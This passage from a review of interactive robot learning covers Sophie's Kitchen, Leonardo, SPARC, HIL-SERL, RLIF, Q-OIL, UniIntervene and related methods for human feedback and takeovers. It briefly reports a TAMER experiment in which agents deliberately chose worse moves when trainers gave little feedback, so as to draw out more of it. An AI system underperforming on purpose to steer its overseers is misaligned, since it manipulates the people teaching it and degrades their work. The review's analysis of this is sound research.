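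Most of these systems account for the teacher's effort only by limiting the number of requests. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which studies agents built on language models, also penalizes each question according to how much work it takes to read and how avoidable it was. The penalty for avoidability is 1 − v/10, where v is a score for the question's value, so a question that scores 9 adds 0.1 and one that scores 2 adds 0.8.

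### Mistakes the learner does not notice

A learner that asks for help only when it is uncertain won't ask when it is confident but wrong. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show this in a driving simulator by comparing a person's decisions to step in with a common measure of uncertainty, the variance of the learner's proposed actions. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the person stepped in, but the measure did not indicate a need for help. On a curve the learner could already handle, the measure indicated a need for help that the person thought unnecessary.

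Their alternative learns to predict when the learner and the expert will disagree. An expert first decides when to correct the learner during one or two drives. The system then trains an estimate that is high where the learner's action differs from the expert's and low where they agree, and it requests help when the estimate is high. It also raises the estimate for the moments leading up to a disagreement, so that it can request help before the learner makes the mistake. With the same amount of expert involvement, the learner completed 82% of its test drives, compared with 58 to 60% for two methods based on uncertainty. Without the early increase in the estimate, it completed 57%. The expert was a program that the researchers assumed to be right, so the result does not show how well the method works with a teacher who makes mistakes.

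An agent can still benefit from asking for advice when it is uncertain. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that asked for advice where it was most uncertain learned to stack blocks faster than one without advice. But the comparison did not include an agent that received the same amount of advice at other moments, so it does not show whether the timing helped. The result with the robot arm makes that missing comparison important.

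Active AMPS has a similar weakness. If a teacher mistakenly approves a wrong action even once, the robot stops asking for feedback in that state and, when alone, prefers the wrong action. Only a teacher who happens to be watching can then correct it.

A learner can still ask for help at useful moments without recognizing its mistake. Amir and colleagues trained a student in a version of Pac-Man without power pellets, the large dots that let Pac-Man eat the ghosts. When they put the pellets back, the student never learned to use them on its own because it had already settled on low values for the relevant features. With a teacher, it improved quickly. The best way for the student and teacher to share the decision about when to give advice was still for the student to ask when it thought a choice was important. Although its values were wrong, they led it to ask at enough of the right moments,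 and the teacher could see what it was missing.

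## Robot designs that change how much people intervene

A robot can change how people teach it without asking them to, because they adjust to where it looks, how long it hesitates and whether it reacts to them. Thomaz and Breazeal changed the Sophie's Kitchen game with this in mind after their first study. Sophie now showed which objects it was considering and reacted immediately to punishment, and players could give guidance through a separate signal.

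### Looking before acting

To give guidance, a player right-clicks on an object, which draws a yellow square around it. Sophie then chooses at random among the actions that involve that object. Without guidance, it chooses among the actions with the highest Q-values.

In the version with gaze, Sophie finds every action whose Q-value is within a fixed margin of the highest, looks for one second at the object each action involves, and then acts. Suppose the margin is 0.05, and picking up the bowl has a value of 0.30, the tray 0.28 and the flour 0.05. Sophie looks at the bowl, then at the tray, and picks up one of them unless the player steps in. When no other action is within the margin of the best one, Sophie looks at only one object before acting. The player can therefore see which actions Sophie is choosing between and how undecided it is.

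More than 75 people played online, and the comparison of guidance with and without gaze appears to cover 53 of them, based on the tests' degrees of freedom. Thomaz and Breazeal measured the share of each player's guidance given when Sophie had three options or fewer, and the share given when she had three or more. The first share was 85% without gaze and 79% with it (t(51) = −2.22, p = 0.015), and the second was 36% without gaze and 48% with it (t(51) = 1.96, p = 0.027). Both tests were one-tailed. Guidance given when Sophie had exactly three options counts in both shares. The breakdown below separates it.

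| Sophie's options when the player gave guidance | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 64% | 52% |
| Three | 21% | 27% |
| Four or five | 15% | 21% |

Thomaz and Breazeal conclude that people gave more guidance when Sophie needed it and less when it did not. But their figures are shares of guidance messages, so they do not show that anyone gave less. For example, a player who sent 100 guidance messages without gaze would have sent 64 of them when Sophie had one or two options, and a player who sent 125 with gaze would have sent 65 at such moments.

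The gaze also changed how long players had to respond. Sophie always waited 1.5 seconds without it, but with it waited about one second when it had one option and up to five seconds when it had five. Players therefore had less time to step in when Sophie had one option and more when it had several, which could produce the same shift even if they ignored where it was looking. A version in which Sophie paused for the same lengths of time while looking straight ahead would separate the two explanations.

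The experiment tested whether gaze could improve the timing of guidance. It included no instruction for players to hold back and did not measure whether Sophie learned better as a result, so it is only indirect evidence about restraint.

A study with a physical robot shows more clearly that visible cues can spare people unnecessary effort. Participants taught Leonardo, a robot with a highly expressive face, the names of three buttons and then had it switch them all on. For one group, Leonardo looked at the button they pointed to, then looked back at them, and made a puzzled gesture when it did not understand. For the other group, it looked straight ahead except when it was about to press or point to a button, and it nodded or shook its head only in answer to direct questions. The analysis covers nine people in each group.

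People checked what Leonardo had learned by asking it to point to a button, on average 1.4 times with the cues and 6.9 times without them (p = 0.015). The cues did not save time in sessions with at most one error, which took 90 seconds with them and 82 without. Sessions with two or more errors took 112 seconds with the cues and 293 without (p = 0.008), although the published averages imply that there were only ten such sessions. The pointing requests were checks on the robot's knowledge, not rewards, but they show people intervening less because they could already see what it knew.

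### Separate signals for guidance and punishment

When people give guidance with the yellow square, the algorithm no longer treats it as reward for Sophie's last action. The guidance narrows Sophie's next choice, much as action biasing does, and the Q-values change only with the reward that follows the action. Thomaz and Breazeal also added a third signal, for encouragement, to find out whether people wanted one, but Sophie treated it as ordinary reward.

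Thomaz first trained 20 agents herself on a simplified recipe, ten with reward alone and ten with both reward and guidance. She then compared two groups of ordinary players, apparently 28 people in all. Every difference between the versions with and without guidance was significant.

| Average needed to learn the task | Expert, reward only | Expert, with guidance | Players, reward only | Players, with guidance |
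|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 152 | 93 | 816 | 368 |
| Attempts | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Failed attempts | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different states visited | 44 | 26 | 124 | 63 |

Guidance helped ordinary players even more than it helped the expert. With guidance, Sophie spent 72% of its time on or near a direct route to the cake, compared with 60% without it.

The table counts Sophie's actions, not the teacher's messages. Thomaz sent one reward after every action, or about 152 per agent without guidance. With guidance, she sent about 93 rewards and also guided Sophie at every opportunity, which could bring the total to 186 messages. Guidance clearly made Sophie learn in fewer steps, but the teacher may have worked harder.

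The other change made Sophie react visibly to punishment, because the lack of a reaction may have discouraged players from punishing it. In the new version, called UNDO, a reward below −0.25 still lowers the action's Q-value, but Sophie also reverses the action if possible, by turning back, putting down what it picked up, or picking up what it put down. It can't reverse using one object on another.

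Suppose Sophie is facing the shelf, where picking up the spoon has a value of 0.10 and picking up the bowl 0.08. It picks up the spoon and the player sends −0.5. The kitchen's standing penalty brings the reward to −0.54, and if the best value in the new state is 0, the spoon's value falls to about −0.09. The original Sophie might then carry the spoon away and not face this choice again for a long time. With UNDO, Sophie puts the spoon back and picking up the bowl now has the higher value, so the punishment takes effect while the player is still thinking about the mistake.

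In an online comparison with 97 players, UNDO reduced failed attempts from 6.9 to 4.4 (p < 0.001). Sophie first baked the cake after 165 actions instead of 209 (p = 0.01). The total actions needed to learn the task fell from 256 to 224, but this drop was not significant (p = 0.095). These results measure Sophie's learning and don't show whether players punished more often once they could see a reaction.

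### Showing the teacher a score

A display beside the game can also influence how people teach. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) tested two displays designed to keep teachers involved. Participants trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris online, as often as they liked for a week. Sixteen saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and 19 saw the game with a chart of how uncertain the agent was about each placement.

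The uncertainty score measured how unfamiliar the current board was:

uncertainty = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

where the d's are the distances from this board to the three most similar boards on which the teacher had given feedback. With distances of 2, 4 and 10, the score is 3.8. If the teacher now presses a button, the current board becomes the nearest match, at a distance of 0, and the score drops to 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.2. It makes no difference which button the teacher presses. Wrong feedback shrinks the bar as well as right feedback does.

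The table gives the averages for each group. In the first four rows, they are multiples of the average for the group without a chart. The fourth row can be calculated from the second and third.

| | No chart | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Pieces placed during training | 1 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Button presses | 1 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Presses per piece | 1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
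| Lines per game after training | 927 | 1,242 | 645 |

Both charts significantly increased the number of button presses. The teachers who pressed most had the worst agents, though neither chart group's final score differed significantly from the no-chart group's (p = 0.27 for the performance chart and 0.24 for the uncertainty chart).

Teachers with the performance chart trained their agents the longest but pressed a button less than half as often per piece as those without a chart. Part of this gap is probably the usual decline in feedback over long training, since better agents also play longer games. Still, the best agents had teachers who gave no feedback most of the time, so the total number of button presses would have been a poor measure of good teaching.

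Li and colleagues suspect that people tried to improve whichever number they could see. After the first 600 pieces, teachers with the performance chart concentrated their feedback on similar boards. Those with the uncertainty chart spread theirs more widely. The chart had drawn their attention to unfamiliar boards, including some from which the agent probably had little to learn, such as those with a tall pile in the middle.

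They also describe an earlier experiment in which TAMER agents picked moves they rated as inferior whenever their trainers had recently given little feedback. The trainers gave feedback more often, but the agents performed worse than ordinary ones. With such a design, the agent deliberately plays worse when its teacher goes quiet, even if the teacher has gone quiet because the agent is playing well.

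Later research still favours informing the teacher. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) find that people can teach better and trust a robot more when it communicates what it has learned. A robot can do this implicitly, through its behaviour, or explicitly, for instance by highlighting on a screen the places it has learned to reach. Baraka and colleagues include the robot's influence on the person's input in their definition of human-interactive robot learning. They warn that the search for general-purpose robots trained on massive datasets may sideline this work.

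### A robot that can also learn alone

If a robot learns nothing while its teacher is silent, the teacher has good reason to keep intervening. Leonardo's designers gave the robot something to do during those silences. *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2007) describes two internal drives, numbers between 0 and 1 that influence what the robot does next.

The novelty drive rises after any change in the robot's surroundings, for 30 seconds the first time a change happens, 15 seconds the second time and 10 the third. The mastery drive is the average success rate of the tasks Leonardo could attempt from its present situation. If it has opened a box in three of four attempts and turned it red in one of four, mastery is 0.5.

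When novelty is high, Leonardo can create a new task with the latest change as its goal. When mastery is low, it can practise a task it already has. When novelty is low or mastery is high, it can try another action on an object. Each task has its own reward, which is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The novelty and mastery drives affect which activity Leonardo chooses but are not part of the reward, so an action does not become more valuable just for being new.

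A person teaching Leonardo can suggest an action, name a result ("Look Leo, it's open"), praise or criticize, or move the toys around. A suggestion makes Leonardo more likely to explore but does not interrupt it, so it may keep practising instead. If it follows the suggestion, it looks at the person afterwards so they can give feedback. It also looks surprised when it sets up a new task and concentrates visibly when it practises one, so the teacher can say nothing for a while and still see that Leonardo is learning.

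*Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots* (Thomaz and Cakmak, 2009) compares sessions in which the robot Leonardo explored alone, apparently twelve of them, with nine in which people guided it. Leonardo had a puzzle box, and the teachers were to make sure that it learned to turn the box's light blue, open the lid and play a song.

| Average per session | Alone | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Actions before first reaching one of the three goals | 11.2 | 3.6 |
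| Tasks learned | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Tasks that involve opening the lid | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Starting situations, out of five, from which it could later open the lid | 0.6 | 1.6 |

With guidance, Leonardo reached the goals sooner and was better at opening the lid, though it still failed from most starting situations. But it learned about a quarter fewer tasks. None of the nine teachers concentrated on the song, the most complex of the three goals. All the differences in the table are significant, but Thomaz and Cakmak tested twelve differences and found only six to be significant, so the weaker results need repeating. Breazeal and Thomaz, in *Learning from human teachers with Socially Guided Exploration*, also report that guidance produces a more focused and efficient set of tasks, while exploring alone produces a broader one.

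The lost variety matters if the owner later wants the robot to do something it hasn't practiced. A robot that has only opened the box will have to learn from scratch when someone asks for music.

Thomaz and Cakmak found a similar trade-off with Junior, a small robot that learned to predict what would happen when it poked or grasped five objects. Junior collected 756 examples by working through positions systematically. In separate sessions, 14 people chose which objects to give it and where to put them. Junior could open one of the objects, a box, only from a few positions. People gave it many examples near those positions, and it learned to predict such rare events better from their examples than from the systematic ones. But 29% of the people never noticed that poking could tip some objects over, so they gave no examples of tipping. If a teacher sometimes leaves the robot to explore alone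 instead of controlling every trial, it has a chance to find what the teacher missed.

### When silence means consent

Leonardo may ignore a suggestion, whereas SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) gives the teacher the final decision on every action and makes the teacher's passivity part of the teaching. In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) tested SPARC in a rebuilt version of Sophie's Kitchen.

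Sophie looks at the object or place it intends to use next and waits two seconds. If the teacher does nothing, Sophie carries out the action and records a reward of 0.25. If the teacher clicks on something else, Sophie acts on that instead and records a reward of 0.5 for the new action. The rejected action gets neither reward nor punishment. The teacher has no reward button, since doing nothing counts as approval.

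Forty people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, used both SPARC and interactive reinforcement learning with the guidance, gaze and UNDO features. Half used SPARC first. They trained three robots with each system, for up to 25 minutes per robot, and then watched each robot try to bake the cake alone.

Robots trained with SPARC baked the cake after 79 of the 120 training sessions, while only five of the 40 participants ever succeeded with interactive reinforcement learning. In the first session, the median training time was 9 minutes with SPARC and 16 with the other system. SPARC also led to fewer failures during training and needed fewer inputs overall, although the difference in inputs was significant in only two of the six sessions. Workload ratings averaged 9.0 for people who started with SPARC and 12.9 for those who started with the other system (p < 0.001).

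Of the 40 participants, 38 preferred SPARC, and half of all participants cited control as the reason for their preference. Ten found interactive reinforcement learning more natural, for example because the robot seemed to think for itself.

Fifteen of the 40 participants also learned to use silence, letting the robot bake a whole cake without a single command before declaring it ready. With SPARC, such a test run shows the teacher what the robot can do and also reinforces every step, whereas with an ordinary reward button the robot would get no feedback from the teacher.

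The comparison put interactive reinforcement learning at a disadvantage. Senft and colleagues used the same simplified update for both systems, in which a reward does not pass back to the steps that led to it. This matters much more when the teacher rewards only some steps than when the teacher approves every step by default. Senft and colleagues attribute most of the failures to players who did not consistently reward correct actions, and note that nearly all of Thomaz and Breazeal's more expert players had succeeded. SPARC also let teachers choose any action, whereas the guidance clicks could not send Sophie to another place. The study shows that SPARC as a whole works well for beginners who know the recipe, but not how much of the benefit comes from counting the teacher's silence as approval.

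### Control, workload and safety

SPARC is safer because the teacher can stop a mistake before it happens, while a teacher with a reward button can only punish Sophie after the eggs are in the oven. One of the researchers trained five robots with each system, following the best possible strategy. All ten learned the task, but those trained with interactive reinforcement learning failed 3.2 times on average along the way, and those trained with SPARC never did.

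That protection depends on the teacher's constant attention. A teacher who looks away for two seconds approves whatever Sophie was about to do, and Sophie learns from it. If all Q-values start at 0 and the learner uses the original game's learning rate and discount factor with SPARC's update, one correction is enough to overturn one accidental approval, but overturning ten takes three corrections. Senft and colleagues saw Sophie get stuck turning left and right because each turn undid the last and the teacher's silence counted as approval of both.

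Even a careful teacher can miss a wrong action. If a beginner robot proposes 14 wrong actions and the teacher has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance of catching them all is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. A designer could instead require a click before every action, so that the robot waits when the teacher does nothing. The robot then couldn't act while the teacher was away, but a recipe of 28 actions would take 28 clicks even after the robot had mastered it. Treating silence as approval suits a cartoon kitchen, where a failure only restarts the game, but it may be wrong for a robot that handles knives.

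Waiting for approval can also be unsafe. In *From Evaluating to Teaching*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues give the example of a car that detects an obstacle. It may have no time to wait for approval to brake, but braking hard for no reason is dangerous too. They suggest different rules for different kinds of action. A robot could then carry out harmless or urgent actions at once and ask for approval of risky actions that can wait.

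The main example is a robot that helped children with an educational task while an adult supervised it through SPARC. The robot could choose among 655 actions, far too many for a panel of buttons. The teacher instead used a picture of the activity on a screen, and the software inferred which action she meant. She also marked the features of the situation behind her choice, which let the robot learn more from each example. After about an hour and a half of teaching, spread over 25 children, the robot working alone chose each kind of action about as often as it had under supervision.

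The teacher noted that the robot often made good suggestions and that she needed to trust it more. She came to trust it towards the end, though never fully. Trust affects how useful a veto is. Teachers who trust the robot too little keep overruling good proposals, so their work doesn't get easier as the robot improves. If they trust it too much, they stop checking its proposals, and the robot treats the unchecked ones as approved.

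She also made a few mistakes and could press a button to delete the wrong examples from the robot's training data. The designers had assumed that her choices would always be right, so the robot could not make amends to a child, for instance by apologizing.

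## Human takeovers in current robot training

A teacher using SPARC can veto every action before the robot carries it out. A robot arm that is learning to plug in a charger may receive 30 movement commands a second, far too many for a person to check one by one. Instead, the person lets the arm move and briefly takes over the controls when it gets stuck or is about to break something.

In recent work on real robots, takeovers seem to have largely replaced human reward. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) reviews human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning on physical robots and lists systems that learn from demonstrations, corrections and takeovers, but none in which a person rewards the robot. The list is not exhaustive, but other new systems follow the same pattern. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, training on each of five tasks starts with 20 successful demonstrations, then the robot practises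 while a person corrects it. Most of these systems still use a reward from the environment, usually a single success signal when the task is complete.

A robot arm learns more from a takeover than from a button press. A reward of −1 marks a movement as bad but leaves countless alternatives, while a takeover shows the arm one movement that a person thought better. Takeovers also cover situations that demonstrations miss. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* explains that a robot trained only on demonstrations ends up in such situations. A person who corrects it there shows it how to recover.

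### One training loop

Many of these systems build on HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Before a robot starts training to push a memory module into a motherboard, for example, a person steers its arm through the task 20 to 30 times with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in every direction. The researchers also train a classifier to recognize whether the module is in place.

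During training, the robot's policy moves the arm. If the module jams against the edge of the slot, the person uses the SpaceMouse to override the policy until the arm is back on course. The learner keeps two stores of data.

| Source | What it supplies | Where the data go |
|---|---|---|
| Person, before training | 20 to 30 demonstrations | Demonstration store |
| Robot, during training | Its own actions and their results | Practice store |
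| Person, during training | Corrective actions and their results | Both stores |
| Success classifier | 1 when the task is complete, otherwise 0 | Attached to the steps in both stores |

For each update, the learner draws half of its examples from the demonstration store and half from the practice store. If the demonstration store holds 2,000 steps and the practice store 20,000, the learner uses each demonstration step ten times as often as each practice step.

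One neural network, the critic, estimates Q-values with nearly the same rule as Q-learning, and another, the policy, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. A correction gets no extra reward for coming from a person. With a discount factor of 0.99, a correction that begins a 20-step route to success has a return of 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. If the robot finds a 10-step route from the same position, its first action has a return of 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, so the robot can learn to prefer its own route.

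Luo and colleagues used the system to assemble a motherboard, a shelf and a car dashboard, to fit a timing belt with two arms, and to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. On almost all tasks, the robot reached a success rate near 100% after one to two and a half hours of training. The engineering magazine Tech Briefs reports 100% for the Jenga task. The robot succeeded about twice as often on average as it did with imitation learning from the same amount of human data, and it worked 1.8 times as fast. The results show that a person's imperfect steering doesn't have to limit the robot's performance, although someone still has to watch the robot throughout training.

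### Turning the takeover into a punishment

HIL-SERL learns from what the person did with the controls but makes no direct use of the decision to grab them. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, built a learner that uses that decision as its only reward:

r = −1 if the person takes over at the next step, and 0 otherwise.

The RLIF paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment. With RLIF, the car learns to avoid situations where the driver has to step in. If the driver takes over, an action three steps before the penalized one has a return of −0.9³, or about −0.73, at a discount factor of 0.9. Slowing down earlier has a return of 0 if it prevents the takeover, so the car learns to slow down.

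RLIF needs no task reward, and the person does not have to steer well, but it assumes that people are more likely to step in when the robot is behaving badly. On simulated tasks, it performed on average two to three times as well as the best of several methods that imitate the corrections, and its lead grew as the simulated experts got worse. In the main simulations, however, the experts were designed to step in at informative times, usually when a value function gave the robot's action a much lower score than their own. A test on a real robot used a human supervisor.

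RLIF treats every action as approved if the supervisor doesn't intervene, because it then gives a reward of 0, the highest available. If the supervisor leaves the room, every action gets that reward, including mistakes. A car that stayed parked would also get it, unless the driver intervened because the car wasn't moving.

### What inaction tells the learner

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model why a person steps in, so that the learner can judge how much their inaction means. They imagine a household robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of the counter. People are more likely to step in if they expect the robot to hit it, if the jar is glass rather than plastic, and if taking over is easy. The model puts these considerations into one formula:

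P(takeover) = Φ(Q(person's action) − expected Q(robot's action) − c)

where c is the effort of taking over and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The expectation covers what the person thinks the robot will do, since they have to decide before they see it act.

Suppose the person's own action is worth 3, and they expect the robot to break the glass jar, which is worth 0. If c is 1, the probability that they step in is Φ(2), or 98%. If the jar is plastic and the robot's expected action is worth 2.5, the probability falls to Φ(−0.5), or 31%.

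Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that the person either expects the glass to break or considers the robot's action as good as their own. If the person does nothing, the learner works backwards from that decision, using the same comparison of gain and effort. With c at 1, the chance that the person expected breakage drops from 50% to about 3%. With c at 3, it drops only to 33%, because a person who finds it hard to take over often lets mistakes pass.

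MILE trains one network to represent the person's mental model of the robot and another as the robot's policy. The two networks learn to jointly predict when the person steps in, and the policy also learns to predict what the person does. The robot can therefore learn from periods when the person doesn't step in.

On a real arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole, MILE succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of three attempts each, while imitation-based methods hardly improved. In a study with ten people, its formula predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network did. The simulated experiments are weaker evidence because the simulated people followed MILE's own formula. The model also considers only the current situation, but Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that real people may wait to see whether the robot gets into trouble it can recover from.

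### When people step in

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with steering robots remotely, as each supervised a simulated robot arm learning three tasks with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, of which people controlled about 40,000. They separately trained a strong policy for each task and used its value estimates to score every situation and action.

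If people reacted to single bad actions, as RLIF's simulated experts do, the robot's actions should have been worse when people stepped in than at other times. They were almost equally good. What differed was recent progress, because takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the value of the situation had levelled off or fallen. The researchers therefore proposed this model:

P(takeover) = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

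where V is the value of a situation, α is the higher probability and β the lower one. The best fit had k = 9, δ = −0.158 and α = 0.6. If the value was 0.80 nine steps ago and is 0.60 now, the model gives a 60% chance of a takeover. If it is 0.75 now, the model uses the lower probability, although the robot has lost ground. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe the trigger as stalled progress, but the fitted threshold requires a clear setback.

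They tested the model on takeovers that they had not used to fit it.

| Model of when people step in | Predicted takeovers that were correct | Actual takeovers it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the true rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Of the three models, the one based on recent progress predicts takeovers best, but about five in six of the takeovers it predicted did not happen. It was more useful as a stand-in for people in experiments. When four people supervised six learning algorithms on two tasks, only this model ranked the algorithms by success in the same order as the people's runs did.

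The participants took over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the experimenters told them to do this, the link between takeovers and progress partly reflects the instructions, which weakens the main finding.

The participants also steered poorly. On average, their corrections implied a route to the goal 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for their demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal. Sometimes the person and the robot had different plans, such as one grasping an object from the left and the other from the right.

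### A bonus that stays with the correction

Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a suggestion about where to explore. It adds a small bonus b to every step that a person controls and trains two critics:

task critic: r + γ · Q_task(next step)

optimistic critic: r + b + γ · Q_task(next step)

The policy learns mainly from the optimistic critic and is weakly trained to imitate the corrections. Both critics use the task critic's estimate of future reward, which keeps the bonus from spreading to earlier steps.

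If a person frees a jammed arm and the task critic values the resulting position at 0.5, then with a discount factor γ = 0.99 and a bonus b = 0.1, the correction is worth 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.595. With a single critic, the mistake that jammed the arm could be worth up to 0.99 × 0.595, or 0.59, because a bonus followed it. With two critics, it is worth at most 0.49. In a test on a grid of 400 squares, a learner with a single critic overvalued the squares it had visited and got stuck. Praise can similarly keep a far-sighted learner near squares it knows. The bonus also matters less as takeovers become rarer, so nobody has to schedule its withdrawal.

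Q-OIL learned best in the trial with four real supervisors, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. One person supervised the training on a real arm, where the tasks were putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates there were 10 to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

The researchers also applied Q-OIL to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The baseline combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections. When two arms had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of attempts after 17 takeovers, while the baseline succeeded in none after 36. In a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of attempts and the baseline in 30%, though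 with only ten test attempts each.

### Handing the takeover to a machine

If people step in when progress stalls, a program might detect the stall and step in for them. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, state the aim as maximizing

the expected sum of γᵗ · r − λ · y over all steps t

where y is 1 when a person intervenes and λ is the penalty for it. The trigger itself does not use λ. It fires when a risk score passes a fixed threshold, and the score is based on

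risk = (1 − V) × Σ γᵣⁱ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

where ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, ε is the progress expected at each step, and γᵣ makes older steps count for less. With ε = 0.02 and γᵣ = 0.9, four steps without progress give a risk of 0.048 if V is 0.3, but only 0.007 if V is 0.9. This prevents needless interruptions near the end of a task. It could also delay help for an arm that jams just short of success.

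When the trigger fires, the system searches a memory of earlier takeovers for a similar difficulty and steers the robot towards a good position that it later reached in that attempt.

*UniIntervene++* by Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) learns during training to choose what controls the arm: the robot's policy, a controller that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, or CodePolicy, which follows a plan for the task using the estimated positions of objects. The reward for this choice is the task reward minus a penalty for each call for help and another for how long the chosen controller runs. At intervals, the system makes the robot work unaided, and it lengthens these periods if the robot keeps making progress.

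Both studies used five real tasks, including tube insertion, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel.

| Study | Method | Success rate | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UniIntervene* | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| *UniIntervene* | UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| *UniIntervene++* | HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| *UniIntervene++* | UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| *UniIntervene++* | UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

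The gain in success in the earlier study, 88 successes in 100 attempts instead of 81, could be chance. The fall in human control is much larger, but it depends on who operates the robot and how readily they step in. With HIL-SERL, a human controlled the robot for 30.5% of steps in the whiteboard-wiping task in the earlier study and 63.1% in the later one. UniIntervene's figure for that task is 10.9% in both, so Lin and colleagues may have reused the earlier result.

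UniIntervene++ also gives the robot a lot of help that the last column does not count. People and automatic helpers together controlled 56% of its training steps, slightly more than people controlled with HIL-SERL. This help declined as the robot improved. In a ring-moving task, for example, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% while its success rate rose from 0% to 88%. In a test without CodePolicy, the robot never succeeded at either of the two tasks. The system therefore saves the operator time during training only if someone has first prepared a workable plan for each task.

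### Trusting corrections only in part

The alternative is to keep the person at the controls and limit how much the learner trusts each correction. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, found that people correct some movements consistently and others erratically. In a phone-charging task, the spread of the corrections differed about threefold between the joints of the arm. BEE starts from a VLA's proposed action and predicts how a person would correct it and how much such corrections vary. It then tries to keep the robot's action within a limit:

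(1/D) Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ 0.3

where D is the number of action dimensions, aᵢ is the robot's action in one of them, hᵢ the predicted correction and σᵢ its spread. Suppose two joints each differ from the correction by 0.1, with spreads of 0.1 and 0.3. The average is (1 + 0.11) / 2, or 0.56, which is over the limit. Halving the difference at the consistent joint brings it down to 0.18, while halving it at the erratic joint only brings it down to 0.51. The robot therefore stays close to the person where people agree and is freer to pursue the task reward elsewhere.

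Across three real tasks and one simulated one, BEE succeeded in 91.2% of attempts, and people controlled 30.5% of its training steps. RLT, which also builds on a VLA but uses corrections without this distinction, succeeded in 57.5%, with people controlling 49.0% of the steps. On phone charging, a method that only imitated the corrections lowered the VLA's success rate from 90% to 63%. HIL-SERL never succeeded on the two tasks where Zhao and colleagues tried it, even with people in control over 90% of the time. But HIL-SERL had to learn a minute-long task in 45 to 90 attempts, while BEE started from a model already trained on hundreds of demonstrations.

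*OHP-RL* uses the critic to decide how far to trust a correction. It treats each takeover as a preference for the person's action over the one the robot had proposed, and gives it the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Q(person's action) − Q(robot's action))))

If the person's action is worth 0.8 and the robot's 0.3, the weight is 0.62. When the two actions are worth the same, it is 0.5. In situations where nobody has stepped in, training pushes the weight towards 0, so the learner follows the task reward and infers nothing from the lack of intervention.

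| Success rate without human help | OHP-RL | SiLRI | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Pushing a ball | 70% | 46% | 36% |
| Moving a sandbag | 68% | 66% | 16% |

SiLRI, the closest competitor to OHP-RL, imitates corrections more strictly. When the person moved the arm to a safe place rather than towards the goal, success with the sandbag fell to 30% for SiLRI and 52% for OHP-RL. OHP-RL also needed fewer takeovers as training went on. Its benefit seems to come more from limiting the person's influence to situations where they chose to act than from comparing Q-values. A version that aimed for a constant weight of 0.5 wherever people had stepped in also pressed the bell every time, though more slowly, while a version with the same weight everywhere succeeded 76% of the time.

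### Failures that a trigger would miss

The bell task also illustrates the main objection to automatic triggers. The arm should press the bell from above, since a push from the side could tip it over. During training, a person stepped in when the arm strayed into an unsafe position. A trigger that detects only stalled progress could easily miss this, because the arm is getting closer to the bell and the estimated value is rising. If the arm sometimes rings the bell from the side, it also receives the task reward for doing so.

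Deng and colleagues acknowledge that UniIntervene may act too early or too late if its value estimates are wrong, and that its memory may contain nothing like the current failure. They still want a person available for rare or unsafe failures. UniIntervene++ also lets a person take over for safety, and the chooser cannot block the takeover.

This reply works only if somebody watches the robot throughout, even if they control it for only 0.8% of steps. An inattentive supervisor lets everything through, as with SPARC's veto. Missed failures also lower the takeover rate, so a low rate could mean that the robot is safe or that nobody noticed the problem. An independent count of unsafe movements would distinguish the two, but success rates would not.

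### From takeovers back to reward

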